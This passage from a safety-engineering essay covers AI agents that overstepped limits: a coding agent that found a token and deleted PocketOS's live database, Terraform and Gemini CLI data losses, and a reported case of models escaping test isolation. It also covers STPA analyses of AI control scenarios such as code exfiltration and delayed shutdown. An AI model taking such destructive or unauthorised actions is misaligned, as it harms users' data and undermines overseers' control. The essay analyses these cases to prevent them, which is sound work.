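The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's project tokens limit where a caller can act, while Crane wanted to limit which actions it could take. A token for the test environment alone would have blocked the deletion, but one for managing the live site's domains might have needed access to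 the live environment.

They also disagree about what happened to the backups, though this made little difference to the rental firms that Saturday. Crane, who wrote before the recovery, quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

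Railway's staff may have misunderstood how their service worked. According to Crane, the chief executive first responded that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet Abdelwahab says the API had always executed deletions immediately. On the web page, the same deletion would have been delayed for 48 hours, during which PocketOS could have cancelled it. After the accident, Railway added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

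Crane says that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear whether those guardrails were switched on, or were meant to stop a call to an outside service.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated text listing the rules it had broken and saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A language model generates such an answer as it does any other text, from its training and the conversation so far, but Crane treats this one as an admission. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, producing what seems likely to appease the user.

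The agent's apology is useful where someone can check it, for example where it repeats a rule from the agent's instructions. It is not evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model might well have produced much the same apology if something else had led to the command. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, so it is uncertain whether the agent mistook the volume for test storage. The deletion command is much better established, because Crane and Railway both print it. To find the cause, engineers could rerun the task many times in a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time, such as the volume's name or whether the token is present.

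Whether the agent failed to meet its specification is also debatable. The rule quoted in the confession forbids destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane says his project rules also applied, but he does not print them in full. If they covered the deletion, the agent broke a requirement, and the accident was partly a component failure.

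Either way, it was an interaction accident. The agent would have prevented it by stopping to ask. A token with narrower permissions or a 48-hour delay would also have prevented it, even if the agent had issued the same command.

### Two similar losses

Some weeks earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the platform that ran his online courses, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that builds or removes whole sets of servers and databases. He put that site on the same infrastructure as the courses to avoid paying for a second setup, although the agent had advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware.

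Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation with a wrong record of what was live and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but its command removed the real platform, including two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

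Terraform can show a plan of its changes before applying them, but this protects the user only if somebody reads the plan. Grigorev writes that he let the agent generate and apply the plan instead of reviewing it himself. Terraform worked as designed, but no person checked the changes before the agent applied them.

In a smaller case from 2025, which involved no outside service, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one file. When the destination folder is missing, a move command commonly renames the file to the folder's name, so each file replaces the previous one. In STAMP's terms, the agent's process model wrongly included the folder.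 Listing the folder's contents after the first move would have revealed the mistake before the next move replaced a file.

### Teams of agents

Some developers divide a job among several agents. One might plan a program, another write it and a third test it, so that each agent's output becomes another's input. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents built with seven popular frameworks. Its latest version covers 1,642 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did in a run. The paper sorts the failures into 14 modes in three groups.

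System design problems are the largest group, at 44.2 percent of failures, and include agents repeating steps or not recognising that they have finished. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 percent, for example when one agent ignores another's input or fails to ask about an unclear instruction. The remaining 23.5 percent are verification failures, where the team of agents stops too early or checks its result badly.

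Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree in a proportion *pₒ* of cases and would agree in a proportion *pₑ* by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Human experts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88, and a language model doing the same labelling reached 0.77 when compared with people. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, these values would mean 94 and 88.5 percent agreement.

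Both are high, but the shares for the full collection depend on the language model's labels, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that different models could give different reasons for a run's failure even with identical information. An earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes, gave shares of 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent. The order of the groups is the same in both versions, so it is probably more reliable than the exact figures. Outsiders can't fully recompute those figures, because the public data contained only 1,242 traces when *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examined them.

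The shares don't show which failures matter most, because many also occur in runs that succeed. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. The runs used the same agent software with three newer models. In the table, recall is the share of true causes the agent found. The last two columns are from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examined the same three models.

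| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separates failed from successful runs better than any other mode. This is partly true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has checked badly. Repeating steps, however, is common in successful runs too. An engineer repairing a live system also looks at the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked.

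Connecting an agent to a stronger model can create new failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model during a task. When something other than the agent decided when to consult, agents had often ignored advice in the runs they failed on a programming test. This was much less common on a test of customer-service conversations.

Cemri's categories also leave out many failures that occur outside the conversation between agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from published research and from software projects on GitHub, and 63 percent of those from GitHub were of types not covered by the 14 modes. When the researchers inspected 50 of the GitHub cases individually, they put the share at 78 percent. The PocketOS accident would also fit the categories badly, because a token and a hosting service, neither of them an agent, turned the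 wrong command into a loss.

Agents with different owners add a further difficulty, because each has information that the others can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that occur only in such arrangements, including some in which an agent fails another agent's user by faithfully serving its own. The assumption that systems are separate can also be wrong. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing in supposed isolation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

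### Better models or better interfaces

Crane expected critics to say he should have used a better model, and replied that he had been using the best one on sale. If so, the best model of April 2026 could still make this mistake, but one accident can't show how often it did, or whether its successors will. The results of Sebin and colleagues are better evidence, and they support the critics' view. With the same agent software, recall ranged from 12.4 to 75.5 percent depending on the model, and the strongest model also had the fewest kinds of failure in each failed run.

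Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't be enough, and that developers also have to change how the agents are organised. According to Sebin and colleagues, rewriting the agents' instructions improved performance by up to about 15.6 percent, while structural changes, such as strict rules for when to stop, improved it by up to 53 percent. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't show how much a stronger model would have improved performance without any reorganisation.

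Both could also be improved. In Artificial Analysis' version of the fault-diagnosis test, Claude Opus 4.7, a successor to the model in the PocketOS accident, had the highest score, 47 percent. Newer models may do better, but the test measures how well an agent finds a fault, so a high score wouldn't show that the agent avoids changing the wrong database.

A simple calculation helps to separate the two claims. Suppose agents carry out *N* tasks a year, a proportion *e* of tasks includes a wrong deletion, and a proportion *r* of those deletions can't be undone. The expected number of permanent losses is

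L = N · e · r

If agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and make one wrong deletion per 100,000 tasks, and one in five of those deletions is permanent, there would be 20 permanent losses a year. Using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would reduce this to two, as would using an interface that makes only one wrong deletion in 50 permanent. Doing both would leave one loss every five years.

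But the gain from the better model is easier to lose. If users respond by giving agents ten times as many tasks, the number of losses returns to 20. They may also give a trusted agent wider permissions or stop reading its plans, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation would predict. An undo period also has limits, but engineers can test it directly, and it helps people who press the wrong button too. It works with any model, which matters because upgrades can bring new errors.

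More skill can make some accidents more likely. The PocketOS agent got past the credential mismatch because it could search the files, recognise a token and write a valid request to Railway. A weaker agent might have stopped at the first error message.

An agent can still cause accidents when permissions and interfaces are well designed. An agent whose job is to delete out-of-date customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and no token can stop it from deleting a current record that looks out of date. A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its whole database was gone, but a rental firm might not notice that one customer's record was missing until that customer came to collect a car.

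## Finding unsafe interactions before a system operates

PocketOS could have found the danger in its setup before it lost its database by listing the commands an agent could send, asking when each would do damage, and checking what the tokens the agent could reach allowed it to do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for this kind of questioning. The analyst starts from the losses to avoid, works out which commands could lead to them, and then looks for reasons a controller might give those commands.

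### The warehouse robot, step by step

The handbook that Leveson wrote with John Thomas in 2018 divides the work into four steps. The analyst begins by naming the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and turns each hazard into a safety constraint. For the warehouse robot, the result might be:

| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A person in the robot's path is nearer than its stopping distance | Death or injury | The robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person |
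| H-2: The robot's load is sliding or tipping | Injury, damaged goods | The robot must not brake or turn so hard that its load moves |
| H-3: The robot is standing in an escape route | Injury, lost service | The robot must keep escape routes clear |

The next step is to draw the control structure. For the robot, commands pass from the remote operator to the planner, the brake controller and then the brakes, and the sensors send feedback the other way. Suppose the makers have added a load sensor to deal with H-2. When the stack of crates is tall, this sensor limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, half the normal deceleration.

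The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. The handbook's form for an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a short guide from a Japanese embedded-systems association, recommends treating this form as a template to fill in. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake gives a brake command during a normal takeoff. The context matters because the same command would be correct after landing.

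For the robot's brake controller and the command "brake", the template gives this table.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not brake when the robot is approaching a person in its path | H-1 |
| Given | It brakes hard while the robot carries a tall stack of crates | H-2 |
| Given too late | It starts to brake when a person is already nearer than the stopping distance | H-1 |
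| Stopped too soon | It releases the brakes while the robot is still rolling towards a person | H-1 |
| Applied too long | It holds the robot in an escape route after the way ahead is clear | H-3 |

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect. Beginners often get stuck here, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the scenarios a fixed structure too, which lets a reviewer look for gaps.

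Take the late braking. The robot is moving at its usual 2 metres per second with a tall load when a worker steps out from between two shelves, 2.5 metres ahead. The detector finds her in the first picture, the scanner measures the distance correctly, and the brakes engage after the usual half-second. With normal braking the robot would need 2 metres and stop half a metre short of her. With gentle braking it needs

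d = 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres

so it hits her at 1 metre per second. Every part has met its specification. The planner chose a speed that was safe for normal braking, because the load sensor sends its signal to the brakes and not to the planner.

This scenario shows that the planner must receive the deceleration currently available and choose a speed from which the robot can stop before reaching anyone who could step out. To keep the half-metre margin with a tall load, that speed is about 1.5 metres per second. A careful engineer could have noticed the problem without STPA, but not by examining the load sensor alone, because the sensor works correctly. The control diagram shows that the planner gets no feedback about the brakes.

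In another scenario, the detector misses the worker. The analyst can require the planner not to treat an empty list as proof of a clear aisle, but the four steps do little to help the analyst work out which workers the detector will miss, or why. Several research groups have adapted hazard analysis to learned components with such questions in mind.

### Deviations inside and around the model

Qi, Conmy and colleagues base *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that chemical engineers have used for about 50 years. A team of experts divides a plant into nodes and combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" with the properties of each node. For "less flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, the team asks what could reduce the flow and what would happen then.

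Their version, HILLS, repeats this at three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The ML-lifecycle level covers collecting and labelling data, setting up the training and deploying the model. The inner-ML level covers the network's layers. The guide word "less" now means too little data, and new guide words include "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered. Qi and colleagues call a problem at the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it can do harm only through the rest of the system.

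They tried HILLS on the vision system of an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it.

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No data passes from camera to classifier | Erratic path | The sensor drops out briefly | Add acoustic guidance |
| ML lifecycle | Wrong labels | Low accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Check the labels |
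| Inner ML | Wrong features extracted | Information lost from the picture | Unsuitable setting in one layer | Change the setting |

Analysts connect the levels by looking for guide words that recur across them. For example, "no localisation" in the model might explain "no action" by the vehicle. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to use the same word at both levels. They also sketch a way to calculate how likely one problem is to cause another, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

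HILLS should add most at the lower levels, but many of its entries there are general advice. From "low accuracy", the makers can't learn what the vehicle will fail to see or what it will then hit. The guide words could still lead to something more specific. In the warehouse, applying "less" to data collection might prompt someone to count the pictures of workers in black overalls. "Incapable", which covers data that nobody can label properly, fits the picture of a worker pushing a trolley.

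### Including the people who build the model

A dataset with too few workers in it also results from someone's decision during development. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA's four steps to development as well as operation, so data teams and model developers appear in the diagrams as controllers. Its guideline, PHASE, is for analysts with no training in system safety.

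They developed it on three cases: a model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the analyses, drawing three control diagrams for each case. The information used in the analyses varied, from one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis model to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators.

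Rismani and colleagues kept most of STPA unchanged when they applied it to machine learning. Their main change was to expand the losses it considers to include losses of privacy, creativity and reputation. They found it hard to draw a system boundary around the model itself, because developers control the training data and the type of model but not what the model learns.

The unsafe control actions fall into three groups. Some are malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that releases too little. Others are poor decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a filter on harmful images. The rest come from bad communication, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause in all three groups, for example between the people who collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

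A rule outside the software can also change the diagrams. If doctors may ignore the sepsis warning, the warning is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model is controlling the doctors. An analyst who looked only at the model would miss this difference.

Four people tested an early draft of the guideline, and their comments led to clearer wording. Rismani and colleagues judged the results themselves, with checks by subject experts and against published work. The study therefore shows that STPA can be applied to such systems, but not that it finds more than another method would.

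### Testing a policy that has no parts

Reinforcement learning makes the control diagram less useful. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts a network that turns observations directly into actions, so there may be no separate planner or tracker to draw. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the mission into phases instead. They train the network on the whole mission, test it on one phase at a time, and add disturbances such as wind, noisy sensors or delayed controls. They use the results to limit where the system may operate, or to change the training and test again.

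Their case is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. For the obstacle-avoidance phase, they wrote a table of unsafe control actions much like the one for the robot's brakes, and scored the drone with a penalty for coming too close:

penalty = −5 × (minimum distance − actual distance) / minimum distance

At 10 centimetres from a tree, the penalty is −3. They then varied the wind.

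| Wind, metres per second | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoided | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

In medium wind, the drone mostly steered either too little or too much. Without wind, it got past a single tree in all 20 flights, but it came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Checking the flights against the written safety constraint revealed this problem, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

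Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is hard to accept because the drone broke the distance rule in still air. Even 20 flights without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The group added wind and a distance penalty to the training but left the results for a later paper.

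The method is closer to stress testing than to original STPA, because experiments replace the analysis of the control structure. This makes it good at finding conditions the network can't handle, but less suited to finding problems in how the drone interacts with the people, aircraft and software around it.

### Language models as assistants

This work takes time and expertise that ordinary software teams rarely have. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that a language model do much of the drafting. They tried this with GPT-4o on an application that recommends hiking trails.

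The model suggested people the application might affect, what each could lose, the hazards that could cause each loss, and safeguards against those hazards. For 20 groups of people, it listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. It then merged similar hazards under a person's supervision until 50 were left. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated some items on the list, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. When they examined their proposed safeguards, they noticed that they had planned a monitoring dashboard without making anyone responsible for looking at it. They also identified upgrading the model too early as an unsafe control action, because data scientists might trust a new version without checking how it works with the trail database.

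The length of the list is also a problem. Several of the 50 entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing safeguards rather than states that lead to a loss. A person still had to decide which entries mattered. Hong and colleagues pursued three (poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent) but not the dangerous trails, which seem much more likely to get someone hurt.

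Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model or analyse hazards superficially. Their article is a position paper with one worked example, so it can't show whether teams with such an assistant would find more of the important hazards. Researchers could test this by giving the same design to teams with and without the assistant and having experts judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

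### Applications to frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but don't describe any systematic way to find hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case in which a company uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to prevent it from sending confidential code outside the company. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut it down.

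Mylius examined one of 18 hazards in detail, exploring four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the developers detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent and the security staff have no authority to overrule its managers. In another, the system sends a command to clear the agent's memory, but nothing checks that the command worked. The auditor may also approve harmful work because the agent's explanations are persuasive. A test of the agent alone would probably miss the first two scenarios, since they depend on the company's chain of command and a missing confirmation signal.

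The analysis made explicit several causes that the sketch had not addressed. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes. So the result is weak evidence that STPA finds what experts in a workshop would miss. A workshop on the same scenario, by people who had not seen the STPA results, would be a fairer comparison.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the company from safety frameworks, regulations and other public material. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They used STPA and a related method for early designs, STECA, which is used to find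 gaps in documents that describe how an organisation intends to control something.

STECA produced about 50 findings. Public documents describe access limits, monitoring and code review in some detail, but they name nobody to manage access policy, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict the system, or report incidents. They name someone who may extend the agent's deployment but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for an agent that acts quickly.

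These are gaps in what companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may well have given someone the authority to pause a system without saying so. They also expect other analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents and find different hazards. Their results are most useful as a list of questions for a company or regulator to answer.

Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help teams do such an analysis themselves. Each prompt connects part of a control loop with characteristics of AI. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple loop during operation, but not yet several agents working together or systems that change their own training.

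### How good is the evidence?

Google, which uses STPA to look for the causes of outages in its online services, has published the best-known figures from industry. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months on a pilot found defects, and that fixing these beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they spent half their time on it, that is five months of one person's work, which costs little compared with four major outages.

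But the sample is one pilot at one company, and Google judged its own work after the incidents, when it was easier to see that a defect would have mattered. The figure also leaves out how many of the other defects the engineers found would never have caused an outage. A fall in outages since then would not be enough to show that the method prevents them, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, say that other methods had already made failures rarer while the services grew.

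*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that most developers design the path for commands carefully but spend less time, if any, on feedback. Drawing the control structure often reveals missing or inadequate feedback, like the load signal that never reached the robot's planner. Google also found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach most people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail.

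MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, of a programme that curates training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took roughly 50 hours in total. By the presenters' own assessment, the result was accurate but not exhaustive.

Controlled comparisons with older methods avoid some of these problems. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to three safety-critical systems. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. Students doing an exercise may not behave like engineers who know their product. A longer list of requirements also doesn't necessarily make a design safer, as the 1,159 hazards of the trail application suggest. Sun, Li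 and Zio (2022) compared STPA with HAZOP, FMEA and a fourth method on automatic emergency braking. Qi and colleagues cite that comparison when they describe HAZOP as easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA.

None of these studies measures how many accidents were prevented. If one project in 20 has a serious accident and STPA halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 projects with STPA and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A more practical test would use the original designs of systems whose later history is known, some with accidents and some without. Teams who didn't know that history would analyse the designs, half the teams using STPA and half using FMEA. Researchers could then count how many of the real causes each team found and how many false leads it listed.

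For now, the case for STPA rests mainly on its logic and on examples. I think this justifies spending 50 hours analyzing a robot that works among people, but not treating the finished analysis as proof of safety.

### Can prediction be enough?

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel doubts that safety can depend so heavily on analysis done in advance. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that nobody can fully specify complex work. Conditions vary, so people constantly adjust what they do, and these adjustments are the main reason work usually goes well. Occasionally the same adjustments combine badly and cause an accident. Safety-I is his term for the effort to prevent things from going wrong, and Safety-II is his term for the effort to understand and support what makes them go right.

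Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel claims that current practitioners assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that risk assessors who believed it would put every risk at zero. She also objects that he treats workplace safety, such as preventing falls, as the same field as the safety of engineered products.

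She criticizes Safety-II's remedy more strongly, calling the approach "a giant step backward" because it depends on operators to adapt. Industries with many accidents have done the same and then blamed the operators. In her view, flexibility and resilience have to be built into the whole system. An operator can adapt only if the design provides the information, the time and the means to do so. The San Francisco outage supports her view, since Waymo's remote staff could not clear the backlog by adapting.

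Much of this criticism leaves Hollnagel's premise intact. Leveson herself accepts that everyday practice often departs from written rules. If those departures usually do no harm, some are probably keeping the work safe, and an analysis based on the written rules will miss them. The two also differ less in practice than their language suggests, because Hollnagel ends by recommending that existing methods continue alongside his own, as Leveson complains.

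STPA requires someone to have thought of a hazard, but not to have predicted every sequence of events that could lead to it. For example, the requirement that the robot must be able to stop for anyone who steps out applies whatever that person's reason for being there. To address gradual changes in everyday work, Carlucci and colleagues supplemented STPA with Hollnagel's method, FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in different tasks can combine. They found that routine variation could slowly make safeguards less accurate and less independent of each other.

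Learned components make Hollnagel's premise more important, since engineers often use them because they can't write a full specification. These components also remove some of the adaptation he relies on. A forklift driver may slow down near the canteen at noon even though no rule requires it. A robot that replaces the driver will do this only if its engineers noticed the habit and put it into the training data or the planner. Safety-II therefore gives engineers good reason to watch ordinary work before they automate it, including the many days when nothing goes wrong.

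Leveson's argument matters most where the component keeps learning. Suppose the robot is rewarded for each delivery and learns to pass closer to workers because they step aside. Collisions are avoided because the workers move, so the robot's record looks good and it learns to pass closer still, until it meets a new employee who doesn't know to move. The makers could prevent this by setting a minimum passing distance that training can't change, but they would first have to notice that the robot's good record depended on workers stepping aside.

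## Safeguards during operation, and the interactions they add

A fixed minimum passing distance limits what a learned planner may do, regardless of its training. Other safeguards also act while the system is running, so they can help even when nobody foresaw the specific error. They limit different kinds of unsafe interaction.

| Safeguard | Example in the warehouse | Interaction it limits |
|---|---|---|
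| Independent channel | The laser scanner stops the robot if anything is within its stopping distance, whatever the planner commands | A wrong output becomes a dangerous movement |
| Uncertainty estimates | The detector sends "41 percent person" along with "pallet" | The planner treats a guess as a fact |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A monitor compares each picture with the training pictures | The planner relies on the detector in conditions it never trained on |
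| Fallback to a safe state | The robot stops and calls the operator | An error spreads before anyone understands it |
| Narrow permissions, with confirmation of irreversible steps | The ordering software can assign jobs but can't change speed limits | One part uses authority that nobody meant to give it, as at PocketOS |
| Staged updates with whole-system tests | A new detector runs on two robots before the rest receive it | A change upsets parts that had adapted to the old version |

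The independent channel is most useful when the learned component is wrong. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that engineers can't yet get strong evidence that an ML component will always work as intended, so safety has to depend on a simpler channel. They recommend several layers of protection. The outer layers may use ML and should work well enough that the simple last layer rarely has to act. But a simple channel can do less, so the scanner can stop the robot but can't steer it out of an escape route.

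Uncertainty estimates help only if the next component can respond usefully to them. In an example from the National Academies committee, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. The committee also wants each ML component to have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test such a detector only on novel inputs they have thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether these resemble those it will receive in use.

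### A monitor for traffic signs

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a monitor of this kind to a model of the whole vehicle's safety. The paper studies a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars that follow a human-driven one at short distances. A neural network trained on a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes reads the speed-limit signs.

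The monitor, SafeML, compares each new picture with the training pictures of the class the network predicted, because nobody knows the true class during operation. It compares the red, green and blue values separately, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one set of values must move to match another. If three pixels have brightness values of 40, 60 and 80, and the training values are 100, 150 and 200, the pixel values must move by 60, 90 and 120, so the distance is the average, 90.

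To judge whether a distance is unusually large, SafeML draws *B* random samples from the training pictures and measures their distances as well. The p-value is the share of samples at least as far from the training set as the new picture:

p = (1/B) · Σ 1[W(sample, training set) ≥ W(new picture, training set)]

SafeML flags the picture as unreliable if the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or less. (One sentence in the paper requires all three colours to differ, but the formula needs only one.)

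The flag then goes into a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, its parents, and the probability of any complete combination is the product

Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | parents of V₁) · … · Pr(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The other inputs are the speed limit on the sign, the car's speed, its distance from the car in front, and the quality of the distance measurements. From these the Bayesian network calculates probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the car falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. The test kept the distances and sensor accuracy constant, with these results:

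| | Speed within the limit as read | Speed above the limit as read |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | Fully safe, 42% | Elevated risk, 32% |
| Flag | Critical ML failure, 54% | Critical ML failure, 42% |

Each cell gives the most probable state. In one case, the car was driving at 40 km/h past a 30 km/h sign that the neural network had misread as 60 km/h. Speed and distance looked normal, so without the monitor the most probable state would have been "fully safe".

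The test shows that the flag can change the outcome, but it hardly tests the Bayesian network. With the other inputs constant, there are only four possible results, and a table with four entries would have produced them too. The detailed results contain six misread signs, all flagged, and four signs read correctly, two of which SafeML also flagged. Arshadizadeh and colleagues deliberately chose misread pictures for the test, so these numbers are a poor guide to error rates on the road. Even if the p-values are exactly right, a threshold of 0.01 applied to three colours will flag between 1 and 3 percent of familiar pictures, so a car that passes 100 signs a day would fall back unnecessarily one to three times.

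The monitor may also miss some misreadings. The misread sign shown in the paper is dark and partly hidden, which changes the distribution of pixel values. But a scratch that makes a 30 look like an 80 barely changes the amounts of red, white and black, so a comparison that ignores where the pixels are would probably not detect it.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the fallback "non-disruptive" but did not test this. Suppose ten cars travel at 25 metres per second with gaps of 12.5 metres, and the simpler cruise control they fall back to needs gaps of 37.5 metres. All nine followers pass the same dark sign and switch to it together. Each gap must grow by 25 metres, so the last car has to drop back 225 metres relative to the leader. If no car drives more than 2 metres per second slower than the leader, this takes nearly two minutes, and for most of that time the last car is too close to the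 one in front.

### Ability and danger

Dynamic risk management, the approach of Schneider and colleagues, is broader and appeared a year earlier. Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't cite it, but both approaches build on conditional safety certificates, which let machines from different makers check during operation whether they can safely work together. In one example, one company's baler controls the speed and steering of another company's tractor. The baler's maker can't know how reliably every tractor will carry out the baler's commands, so the certificate lists what the baler can guarantee for each level of guarantee from the tractor. The baler might then limit the speed based on the tractor's guarantee. This approach addresses interactions between systems with different owners, which the platoon test did not examine.

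Dynamic risk management also separates what a system can currently do from how dangerous its situation is. Fog impairs a camera equally on an empty road and outside a school, but the car may need to slow right down only outside the school. In the platoon test, a flagged sign led to the same state wherever the car was.

The main purpose, however, is better performance. Designers normally assume the worst conditions, but a system that monitors itself can drive faster or closer to other cars when conditions are good. Schneider and colleagues add that overly cautious driving does not necessarily improve safety. This use makes the monitor's errors more dangerous, though. A monitor that can only add caution will at worst cause needless stops, which can also be harmful. If it can also shorten the distance between cars, wrongly reporting good conditions can lead directly to a collision, so the last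 layer has to keep a minimum distance that the monitor can't change. Schneider and colleagues describe their approach as a vision and have built and tried only parts of it.

### The experimental F-16

Every safeguard adds a component with its own errors and connections. In Leveson's example of a NASA aircraft, all the software problems in flight tests came from the aircraft's redundancy. The aircraft was a modified F-16 with three digital flight computers and an analogue backup. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the tests. Rushby reports in *What FM can offer DFCS Design* that the manufacturer did not synchronise the computers because it feared that doing so could let lightning or electromagnetic interference disable all three at once.

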